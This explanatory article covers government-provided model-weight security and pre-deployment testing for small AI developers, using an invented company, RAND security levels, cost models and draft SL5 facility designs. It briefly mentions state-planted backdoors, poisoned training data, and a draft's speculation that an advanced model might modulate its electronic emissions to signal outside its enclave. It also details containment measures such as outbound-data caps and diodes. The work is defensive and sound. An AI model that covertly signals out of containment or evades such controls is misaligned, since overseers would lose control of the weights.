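# Government-provided weight security and safety testing for new AI developers

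## What would governments provide, and to whom?

Government-provided weight security and safety testing is public support for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, given as services and facilities instead of money. A company could train and run its model in a secure, government-hosted facility, and government specialists would examine the model for free before the public could use it. The package would matter most to new entrants, meaning companies or groups that start to build advanced general-purpose models without the staff, capital or facilities of established developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Britain and the United States already run parts of it, other parts exist only as proposals, and no government is known to offer the whole package to new developers.

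An invented company, Alder, can illustrate how government support would work as a whole. Alder has forty employees, one promising language model, computers rented from a cloud provider, and no security team. Two engineers manage passwords when their other work allows. The file that holds the trained model sits in a storage account that most of the technical staff can open, and somebody may have a copy on a laptop. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that researchers at AI developers still sometimes keep such files on their own machines.

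With the full package, Alder would move the file into a secure enclave, an isolated facility (or part of one) with strict limits on who and what can enter or leave. Its engineers would keep training the model there. Its customers would send questions and get answers, but nobody at Alder could take the file out. The government or its contractor would supply the guards, monitoring and background checks. Some weeks before launch, government testers would try to make the model help with a cyber-attack or a weapon, tell Alder what they had found, and leave it time to fix the problems. Alder would still pay for its engineers and data, and perhaps for its computing time.

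### What a thief gets

Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its outputs fit the training data. These numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them can run and alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only computers for inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs. The report put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These prices are more than two years old, but the gap between them explains why weights attract thieves more than almost anything else a developer owns.

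The theft is also irreversible. A developer that notices misuse of its own service can close the account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects a copy on someone else's computers, and whoever holds that copy can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The developer may not know about the theft, since the original file is still in place. RAND counted at least one known case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

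Some developers publish their weights on purpose. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that they too lose control of the weights when they do. If Alder planned to publish, an enclave would protect its model only until launch day, and the testing would matter more because Alder could never recall the release. An enclave also doesn't hold everything worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which are found in source code, documents and people's heads. Someone could pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation.

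### How much protection, and against whom

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, and set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system's level depends on which attackers it can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | One typical measure |
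|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door without choosing a target | Staff log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
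| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Except in production use, weights stay on a network with no link to the outside world |

The laptop alone would keep Alder below SL2. Even at SL2, Alder would be vulnerable to its own staff, because that level does not cover attacks by insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The higher levels are less settled than they look in the table, because RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed more about the rest. A few thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

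In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029. The paper is a first draft from a non-profit task force with members from the leading developers. It describes the attacker as the equivalent of a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Alder has forty people, none of whom works on security full-time.

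### What testing adds

An enclave protects a model's weights from thieves, but it doesn't prevent the model from telling a paying customer how to make a nerve agent. Developers rely on safeguards for that: training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Pre-deployment testing examines both the model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before public release, while the developer can still change them with little disruption to others.

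The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests leading models in this way. It checks whether they can help with cyber-attacks or with chemical or biological misuse, whether they can act autonomously, and whether their safeguards are weak. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and was renamed CAISSI in 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

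Alder would receive a list of findings and would still decide for itself whether to release its model. Neither service grants a licence. The British trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI did not intend its results to classify models as "safe" or "unsafe".

### Supplying and requiring

A government can also pursue the same goals by setting requirements. For example, a ministry that pays for Alder's computing could make SL3 and an outside safety test conditions of the grant. Similarly, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the US government work with industry to raise security requirements for AI developers and data centres.

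If the government makes security and testing a condition, Alder hires the security staff, buys the equipment and finds a tester, and the state checks the result. This costs the taxpayer little and lets the company choose its own methods, but for a firm of forty people the expense could use up much of the grant or deter the founders from applying. If the state supplies the protection instead, it pays for it, and Alder comes to depend on it. A condition set at SL5, the top of the scale, may be impossible for any company to meet, in which case requiring it of a start-up would amount to a ban. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private background checks can ever be good enough for SL5, or whether developers will need the government's own vetting or new legal powers.

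In practice, proposals mix these approaches. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 work, proposes that the US government build and own highly secure AI data centres. The plan, published by the think tank IFP (Institute for Progress), leaves open whether the use of such security tools should be compulsory, rewarded or voluntary. It barely covers firms like Alder. Its pilot sites would serve government clients, and would take in other models as an emergency measure if securing them proved critical after training. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published in The Cipher Brief before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, proposes a lighter form of support that needs no government-built facilities. A lead agency would offer AI developers tailored security services, modelled on an Energy Department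 programme that shares information about cyber threats with power companies.

Recent American policy has moved towards public responsibility for security, at least for the leading developers. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June directive requires agencies to guard the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models, and their data centres against foreign adversaries. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the security of these companies as a national duty rather than leave it to private business judgement.

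The difference between offering safety tests and requiring them has already blurred, because companies may not dare to refuse a free test. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models 30 days before release. By October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) treated it as de facto licensing.

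### How far the package is a public good

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) gives economists' usual definition of a public good: nobody can be excluded from the benefits, and one person's use does not diminish another's. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which the package seems to qualify because the state would pay and society would gain. A private good, such as a sandwich, meets neither condition. A club good, such as a swimming pool, lies in between because the owner can keep non-members out, but members can share it until it becomes crowded.

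Published test methods and open-source tools come close to the definition. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, an open-source software library for testing models. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* lists start-ups among the intended users. Alder can download Inspect without making anyone else's copy worse. The AI Security Institute has since published a Playbook on how it evaluates models, because it believes sharing its methods lowers the barrier for others.

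This holds only for what a tester is willing to publish. In 2024, techUK reported that AISI would keep the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a separate American programme that measures how well models perform set tasks (at first, image analysis in fields such as genomics), keeps its test data private for a similar reason. Some of the most useful test material would lose its value if it became a public good, because developers could train their models on the questions and the scores would then mean little.

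Space in a secure facility is a club good. The operator can exclude people, and once the walls, guards and monitoring are in place, a second tenant takes almost nothing from the first until the chips, electricity or vetted staff run short.

Testers' time is a rival good, because a week spent on Alder's model can't be spent on anyone else's. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and can run several testing exercises at once, but its capacity is still limited. Places in AITE are limited too. NIST (2026) opened the programme to anyone who accepts its participation agreement, but NIST's road map allows for only "a very limited number" of additional models in the first phase and a small number in the second. In economists' terms, hands-on testing is a private good that the state provides for free.

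"Public good" is therefore only partly accurate as a name for the package, because it fits the outcome better than the services. If Alder's weights stay secure and its model refuses to help with nerve agents, people who have never heard of Alder are safer too, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit. Nagar and Eaves similarly treat public computing as an input to public goods such as scientific knowledge. The distinction matters in practice because a government with limited enclave space and a limited number of testers has to choose whom to serve, whereas free software needs no rule about who may have it.

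### Why a government might want more developers

Competition is one reason to want more AI companies, even though fewer would be simpler to protect. A handful of sellers can charge high prices and set the terms of access for everybody else. The same thinking appears in Europe's industrial policy. Nagar and Eaves link the European Union's public computing programme for start-ups to the Draghi report on competitiveness, which called for better support for new high-technology firms.

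The other reason is variety. If hospitals, banks and ministries all rely on the same two or three models, an attacker could use a single flaw, such as a prompt that gets past the safeguards, against all of them at once. Models from other developers might have different flaws and fail at different times.

Advocates have argued for these benefits but have not measured them. The case for variety depends on newcomers building models that differ from the incumbents' models, and newcomers often learn from the incumbents. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on outputs from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a model trained on another model's outputs could well pick up its faults. Ten companies may have only three or four independent designs between them, but they would still have ten sets of weights to protect.

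## Why would a new developer not protect its own weights well enough?

Alder has a good reason to guard its model, which is most of what the company owns. A thief would have no training costs to recover and could undercut Alder's prices, and investors might not fund a second attempt. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), sets out the argument against government involvement on these grounds. Developers want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, several leading laboratories have published security commitments, and many have the money and skill to keep them. The case for public help therefore has to show that a company acting in its own interests would still invest too little in security.

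### Harm to others, and the race

Sella Nevo's 2025 proposal for IFP gives two reasons why a new developer would not protect its weights well enough. One is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises its system. Nevo's example is a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model for use in wartime, which doesn't hurt the company's profits until the war comes. Similarly, if a state steals Alder's weights and strips out the safeguards, most victims of the cyber-attacks that follow will be neither customers nor shareholders of Alder. Economists call such harms to outsiders externalities. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) made the same point about business in general, warning that externalities may lead private firms to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity.

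The other reason is competition. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind them. Security also slows down engineers, who have to wait for approvals, reach the model through restricted software, and can't copy it to another machine to try something out. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of leading laboratories who described a lax approach to safety and security and attributed it to a wish not to slow progress. Every company might prefer that the whole industry had strong security and still refuse to adopt it first.

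As evidence, Nevo pointed to the laboratories' public promises. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, although SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These were the companies' positions in 2025. Because a company can do more than it promises, they are better evidence that the companies were reluctant to bind themselves than of how secure they actually were.

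### How much would Alder choose to spend?

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a widely used model of how a company decides what to spend on security. As *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) restates it, a risk-neutral company picks the level of spending that minimises the sum of its expected loss and that spending.

Let v be the chance of a theft if Alder spends nothing extra, L the loss from a theft, z the spending, and α a measure of how fast spending works. In the simplest of the curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, spending z lowers the chance of theft to v/(αz + 1). Alder then looks for the z that minimises

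vL/(αz + 1) + z

The expected loss falls as z rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Alder should stop where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

Suppose v is 0.5, α is 0.2 per $1 million, and a theft would cost Alder $100 million. These figures, like Alder, are illustrative. Then αvL is 10, its square root is about 3.16, and Alder does best by spending about $10.8 million, which cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 16%. Now suppose a theft would also do $800 million of harm to other people. Including that harm raises L to $900 million, and the same formula gives spending of about $42.4 million and a 5% chance of theft.

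| | Counting only Alder's loss | Counting everybody's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $100m | $900m |
| Best spending | $10.8m | $42.4m |
| Chance of theft | 16% | 5% |
| Alder's expected loss plus its spending | $26.6m | $47.7m |
| Expected harm to others | $126m | $42m |

Spending the higher amount would leave Alder $21 million worse off and everyone else about $84 million better off. Alder stops at $10.8 million because that is the amount its own interests justify, not because it is careless.

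For very small companies, the formula can put the best spending at zero. This happens when αvL is 1 or less, which with the same v and α covers any loss up to $10 million. Owners can't lose more than their company is worth, so if Alder were worth $10 million in total, it would have no financial reason to spend anything extra, though a theft might harm outsiders as much as before.

Racing against rivals raises the price of security in the same calculation. If each dollar Alder spends on protection also causes a dollar of losses from delay, its best level of spending drops to about $6.2 million and the chance of theft rises to 22%. Much of that extra cost would disappear if Alder's rivals had to slow down too, because the losses come from falling behind them.

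Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the curves they studied, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extended the result by showing that counting harm to outsiders raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of that expected harm. In the example, the limit on the increase is about $147 million, and the actual increase is $32 million. If the model fits the threat, even a large externality doesn't justify unlimited spending.

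### When the thief is a state

The Gordon-Loeb model fits a state attacker badly. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes the original model as static, with a constant probability of attack. That suits hackers who attack indiscriminately, but a state picks a target for what it holds, studies the defences, and tries again if an attack fails. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who, like the defender, weighs costs and benefits. With such an attacker, the Gordon-Loeb figure is too low for broad ranges of vulnerability, and a defender may have good reason to spend as much as the whole potential loss. So $10.8 million could be too little even for Alder's private interests.

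Making an attack expensive may not help much either. RAND's 2024 report notes that people often judge a system's security by the cost of breaking in, such as $500,000 for a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code. But a state that has already built tools and found flaws can reuse them, so each further attack costs it far less.

It is also doubtful that the chance of theft falls smoothly as spending rises. According to RAND, extra spending against malicious code does not make up for a gap in physical security or for an employee who takes bribes, and one forgotten copy of the weights can make all the other protections useless. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Against a top attacker, spending may therefore achieve little until all the protections are in place. Suppose the chance of theft stays at 50% until Alder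 buys a complete package, and then falls to 5%. The package would be worth up to $45 million to Alder and up to $405 million to everyone together. At any price in between, Alder would buy nothing, and a grant that bought only half the package might not reduce the chance of theft.

This formula is therefore not reliable enough for setting a budget. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool built on such models, warns that the inputs are hard to estimate in real situations and mentions a published counterexample to the Gordon-Loeb results. The argument that a company may spend too little is more reliable than the formula's figures. As long as security lowers the chance of theft and outsiders bear part of the loss, a company has no reason of its own to spend more than society would want, and often has good reason to spend less.

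### How long the higher levels take

A company may be unable to get some kinds of protection on its own, however much it is willing to spend. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that AI laboratories can reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. It argues that only a government can designate and run secure sites with classified protections, or provide the counterintelligence to catch people recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

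The study mainly aimed to rank priorities, and its method is much more relevant to the ranking than to the timelines. Researchers interviewed five of the 30 experts they invited to scoping interviews, then listed about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and scored the projects for importance. Seven more experts scored the effort each project would take. Partnerships between governments and AI companies ranked sixth for importance but were not among the ten most cost-effective projects. Their cost-effectiveness score was 0.17, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a public hub of security tools and guidance.

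The figures of one, two to three, and five years did not come from this scoring. Specialist authors wrote the detailed sections from their own knowledge and research, and the section on partnerships does not show how the figures were derived.

Some of the authors also have a commercial interest. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories and governments, and two of the three own shares in it. Their disclosure statement lists public-private partnerships among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. A fourth author co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to its peer reviewers and asked them to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured these interests.

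Sella Nevo is one of the study's two senior authors, so it is hardly an independent check on the IFP proposal or RAND's 2024 report. Its five-year figure for SL5, counted from July 2026, gives a date of mid-2031, but the non-profit task force behind the draft standard is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Both timelines are best treated as informed guesses.

### Would the same timetable hold for forty people?

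Alder would probably need more than a year to reach SL3, because it starts further back than most leading laboratories. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. She added that none of this is public. If she is right, the estimate of "about one year to SL3" applies to a company that has almost completed SL2, and Alder hasn't reached SL2.

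Staffing is a bigger obstacle. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a speaker recalls that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers to a few dozen people in about two years, with plans to double again. Alder's entire workforce is roughly that size. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already calls for qualified security staff to be available at all times. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, an elite outside team to attack the system, and people with experience of state-backed hackers. At SL4, the company's own team must be able to find software flaws that nobody has reported. These tasks are not much smaller for a company with few employees. Even the $10.8 million in the example is $270,000 per Alder employee.

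Being small has some advantages. A few of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which Alder could do this week. Leading laboratories can have up to billions of lines of code to secure, according to IFP, and Alder has far less. It would also get many basic protections by using a modern cloud provider properly. Alder could realistically reach SL2 within a few months, but SL3 within a year looks doubtful without outside help. SL4 would require a security operation that might be about as large as the rest of the company.

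The externality argument is strong only once a newcomer's model has dangerous abilities that are still hard to get elsewhere. If Alder's model can do nothing that a freely downloadable model can't, a thief gains little and outsiders lose little, so the $800 million in the example shrinks towards zero. But a company can develop a model with such abilities faster than it can build a security team, and a government that waits for proof of them may act too late.

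### Cash, duties and bargains

An unconditional grant wouldn't change how much Alder saves from each extra dollar it spends on security. Alder's best security spending would therefore stay at $10.8 million, and the rest of the grant would probably go on computing. The exception is a company that couldn't otherwise afford to spend that much, which is a real possibility for a start-up.

A matching grant would work better, because it lowers the price Alder pays for security. For Alder to choose $42.4 million of security, the state would have to pay eight-ninths of every dollar, or about $37.7 million in all. But it would be hard for the state to know what the money bought. Servers, engineers and building work can serve both security and ordinary business, and Alder has a strong incentive to count ordinary spending as security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, assumes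 that outsiders can't observe how much a firm invests in cybersecurity.

Firms in the Bank of Canada's model also spend too little, and a legal duty can correct this. A regulator can set a minimum level of investment or make firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients. Liability would have a limited effect on Alder, because it would go bankrupt long before paying $800 million. A minimum standard suits the problem better. It also deals with the race, since rivals have to meet it as well, though foreign rivals might not. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict American rules could give competitors in China an advantage.

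Mitch and colleagues compared governance models and rated compulsory government standards highest for security and likely compliance, but worst for the burden on industry. In their review of existing American regimes, they note that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the rules on classified information and defence cybersecurity as significant barriers to government work. Inspectors also need to check that firms follow the rules. The Pentagon at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit of a sample found that some lacked multifactor authentication and managed known weaknesses poorly. They could not establish which regimes produce the best security, because too little data on the regulated firms is public.

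Tim Fist's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* instead proposes that the US government choose regions for very large AI data centres, speed up their permits, prioritise their orders for turbines and transformers, and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing firms would commit to protecting against state-level attackers. Security would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because a company that accepted the conditions would build sooner than one that refused. Investing in security would therefore become, in Fist's words, "a sensible commercial decision".

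The bargain doesn't suit a newcomer. Fist's zones are for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, each of which would need the output of several nuclear power stations. Alder rents its computers, so it has no construction permits to speed up, though it might benefit as a tenant in somebody else's building. A government would have to offer a small company something else that it badly wants, such as computing time. As with a legal duty, Alder would still have to find the staff to meet the conditions.

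### When a service beats money

Economists generally presume that giving cash is better than providing a service in kind, which here would mean a secure facility and the people to run it. Someone who receives money can buy the service or something more useful, so cash is worth at least as much to them as a service of the same cost. For example, free protection that costs the state $42.4 million would be worth only about $21 million to Alder, which would much rather have the money.

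That presumption is about the recipient's welfare, but here the public is paying mainly to protect other people. In the example, the same free protection cuts the expected harm to outsiders by about $84 million. Alder would prefer an unconditional cash payment, but that would leave outsiders almost as exposed as before. The protection takes $42.4 million of public spending and provides about $106 million in total benefits to Alder and everyone else.

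Government-provided security improves a company's protection only to the extent that it exceeds what the company would have bought anyway. If the state supplied $10 million worth of ordinary security, Alder could cut its own spending from $10.8 million to $0.8 million and put the savings into training. Its defences would be no stronger, and public money would in effect have paid for computing. Small gifts of software or advice can still help a company that is ignorant or short of cash, but they don't fix the underspending that arises because some of the harm from theft falls on others.

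A matching grant could in principle reach the same level of security at slightly lower public cost, so the case for a government service is strongest where money can't buy what the company needs. No contractor can sell Alder a foreign intelligence service's target list or the powers behind a government background check. Other help can be bought, but few people know how to stop a state-backed attack, and grants to ten start-ups may mostly raise those people's salaries.

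A ministry that runs the facility can also inspect its security directly, whereas one that only pays for the company's security has to trust the company or hire auditors. This advantage depends on the ministry being competent, since public ownership doesn't by itself fix weak security.

A shared security provider may also account for harms that individual companies ignore. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) reports earlier research in which a managed security provider, a firm that handles security for many clients, considers how each client's protection affects the others. A commercial provider would still have little reason to consider harm to people who aren't its clients, while a government is at least supposed to.

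These considerations suggest different remedies at different security levels. Up to about SL3, Alder can buy most of what it needs, so a matching grant with an audit, or a legal minimum with free help, could be enough. The US government has already offered such help to small defence contractors, in the form of counselling and compliance training. At SL4, an established laboratory may be able to build the protection privately, while a newcomer probably needs to share somebody else's. At SL5, Gekker and colleagues estimate that money alone isn't enough and that the state has to supply at least part of the protection itself.

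Even if the government provides security for free, working in the secure facility could slow Alder down. Suppose again that each dollar's worth of protection causes delay that costs Alder a dollar. Inside the facility, Alder would face $42.4 million in delay costs and about $5 million in expected loss, for a total of about $47 million. If it stayed outside and bought its own modest protection, its total cost would be about $35 million, so it would turn down the free place. To persuade Alder to accept, the government would have to reduce the delay, offer something valuable with the facility, such as fast computers, or hold Alder's rivals to the same standard.

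## What would a secure government-hosted facility consist of?

How much a secure facility would slow Alder down depends on its design. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) describes most of the parts such a facility would need. They wrote it for leading AI companies that protect their own models, and the company's security chief would decide whether the building passes. A government host could still use the draft, because its building rules come from the American standards for SCIFs, the sealed rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The draft covers only what an owner must arrange years ahead, such as construction, chips and vetted staff, and leaves most routine controls to existing federal standards.

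### The network and the enclave

Suppose Alder brings its weights to the facility on an encrypted drive. Everything from outside, including code and training data, first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans for hostile content, such as doctored training examples that would give the model a hidden fault, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

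The weights then enter the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join several buildings, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, through encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclave is a smaller network inside this one. It contains the machines that use the weights directly to train the model, fine-tune it, run it, or let researchers study its inner workings. Each enclave occupies a single site. Someone must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there, and the chips check the signature before executing anything. The draft also bans interactive coding, which means typing commands and seeing the results at once, inside the enclave because a programmer would need only minutes to write a tool that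 could copy the weights.

Even with signatures, an attacker who controls the host computer might run approved operations in an unapproved order, and so leak data that no single operation would leak. The chip could also check the order, or engineers could combine the operations into larger fixed units and verify each unit. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either remedy will work for ordinary training and inference.

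### Rooms, people and parts

The enclave's hardware stands in a room whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Radio shielding surrounds the room because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that can reveal what it is processing to someone with a nearby receiver. The racks that hold the weights have their own shielding, rated to weaken a signal by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold. According to the draft, an advanced model could perhaps also vary these emissions deliberately to communicate with the outside. The draft leaves open whether the racks need the full rating.

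Every job falls into one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the shielded room without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights also need two people's approval. Staff fill in a background form modelled on the one for government clearances, and those at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their referees. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

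The chips are harder to secure than the room. Weights have to be unencrypted while a chip calculates with them, so the chip must hide them from the host computer, encrypt whatever it sends to neighbouring chips, and resist tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and current commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. A buyer who wants stronger protection has to persuade the manufacturer years before the chip exists. Alder lacks the influence to do this, but a government that buys for many tenants might have it.

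Parts can also arrive compromised. The draft calls for an inventory of suppliers, checks on outside developers, X-ray and electrical examination of critical components, and tests on a sample of chips to confirm that their security features work. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage sourcing from China, work that no single tenant could do.

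### What the draft may need from government

Vetting is the clearest gap, because a private employer can use only lawfully accessible private sources. Classified contracts or information-sharing arrangements with the government could let it check more. Thiergart and colleagues also mention two products that a company can normally get only through government work: encryption devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) certifies to a higher standard than commercial ones, and chips from the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme. They also ask whether a company's certification of its own building gives the same assurance as government accreditation.

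A state-run facility could fill all of these gaps, though requiring ordinary clearances might create a new problem. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that American clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers in jobs that are hard to refill. The draft does not settle how to screen these engineers to an equivalent standard. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include help with vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that such help would be especially valuable for keeping foreign employees working on advanced models. Access to a government room would not be enough by itself. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that companies hoping to use the Pentagon's planned mobile SCIFs will still need their own clearance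 for classified work.

### The cap on outbound data

A hardware limit on the speed at which data can leave the enclave is the last defence. It works even if every other protection has failed and nobody has noticed the theft. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model, but the arithmetic is simple. Take 2 terabytes of weights and a limit of 1 megabit per second:

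2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The thief would need the link's full capacity for those six months, so no legitimate answers could get out. The same link is fast enough for text. At about four bytes per token, it carries roughly 30,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. An operator can serve more requests over the link by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer, or by sending out only a short plan for a weaker model outside the enclave to carry out.

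The protection depends on the weights being far larger than the legitimate output, so it weakens as the stolen file gets smaller.

| What leaves at 1 megabit per second | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| A rougher copy, with 4 bits per number instead of 16 | 500 gigabytes | 46 days |
| A small model's weights | 100 gigabytes | 9 days |
| A short file of source code | 10 kilobytes | Less than a tenth of a second |

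Alder's model may well be closer to 100 gigabytes than to 2 terabytes, so its cap would have to be tighter, leaving less room for customers' answers. The last row of the table is a problem for everyone because, as Thiergart pointed out in *Security*, a valuable algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code, and no usable cap would stop that from leaking.

The cap also affects training spread over several sites. The sites must keep exchanging updates to work on the same model, and a full update can be about as large as the weights. At 1 megabit per second, exchanging 2 terabytes would take the same 185 days. The draft therefore forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. It speculates that sites could exchange drives once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. It acknowledges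 that the rule may make distributed training infeasible and requests evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state.

Commercial practice is moving in the opposite direction. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from NIST and CAISI, describes how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train a model together in near real time. Developers do this because a single site cannot supply enough power and cooling. If the cap stays, developers will have to fit their largest training runs at one site or find a way to train across sites with far less communication. Alder would lose nothing at first, because one building can easily hold a forty-person company's training run.

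### A facility for inference only

In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart listed whether inference could continue at SL5 as an open question. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) gives a qualified yes. It proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run trained models and protect them from the most advanced states.

The design divides the system into separate parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the weights in another. Data passes between the parts through one-way links called data diodes. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. Questions reach the model through an inward diode, and answers leave through an outward one. Because the outward diode would carry stolen weights as readily as text, the rules for what may cross between the parts are as important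 as the diodes.

RAND wants those rules formally verified, meaning that engineers prove mathematically that a component meets its specification exactly. Such proofs are practical only for small, simple components, which is why the design has so few features. The proofs also don't show that the specification covers every attack. Gekker and colleagues apply the same idea to a single device, a purpose-built module for holding weights. It would be simpler than a commercial graphics chip and so perhaps easier to verify, but they don't consider it a complete solution.

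*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by Comer (of RAND) and Young (2026), shows how much must be removed from an AI data centre to protect it from a state. Comer and Young began with the losses that the owner most needed to prevent, listed the steps in running a data centre, and removed every step and feature that its purpose didn't require. This left a custom system with fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what could be brought in, and very few people on site. It would work intermittently, and its users would have to tolerate delay. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

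Inference can run under many of these restrictions because the weights don't change while the model runs, the software can stay the same for months, and questions and answers are small. A ministry that wants a long intelligence file analysed by tomorrow may not mind the wait, but Alder's customers expect answers within seconds. They also want the model to search the web, read their company's documents and act through other software, all of which require a network. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that its restrictions limit general use.

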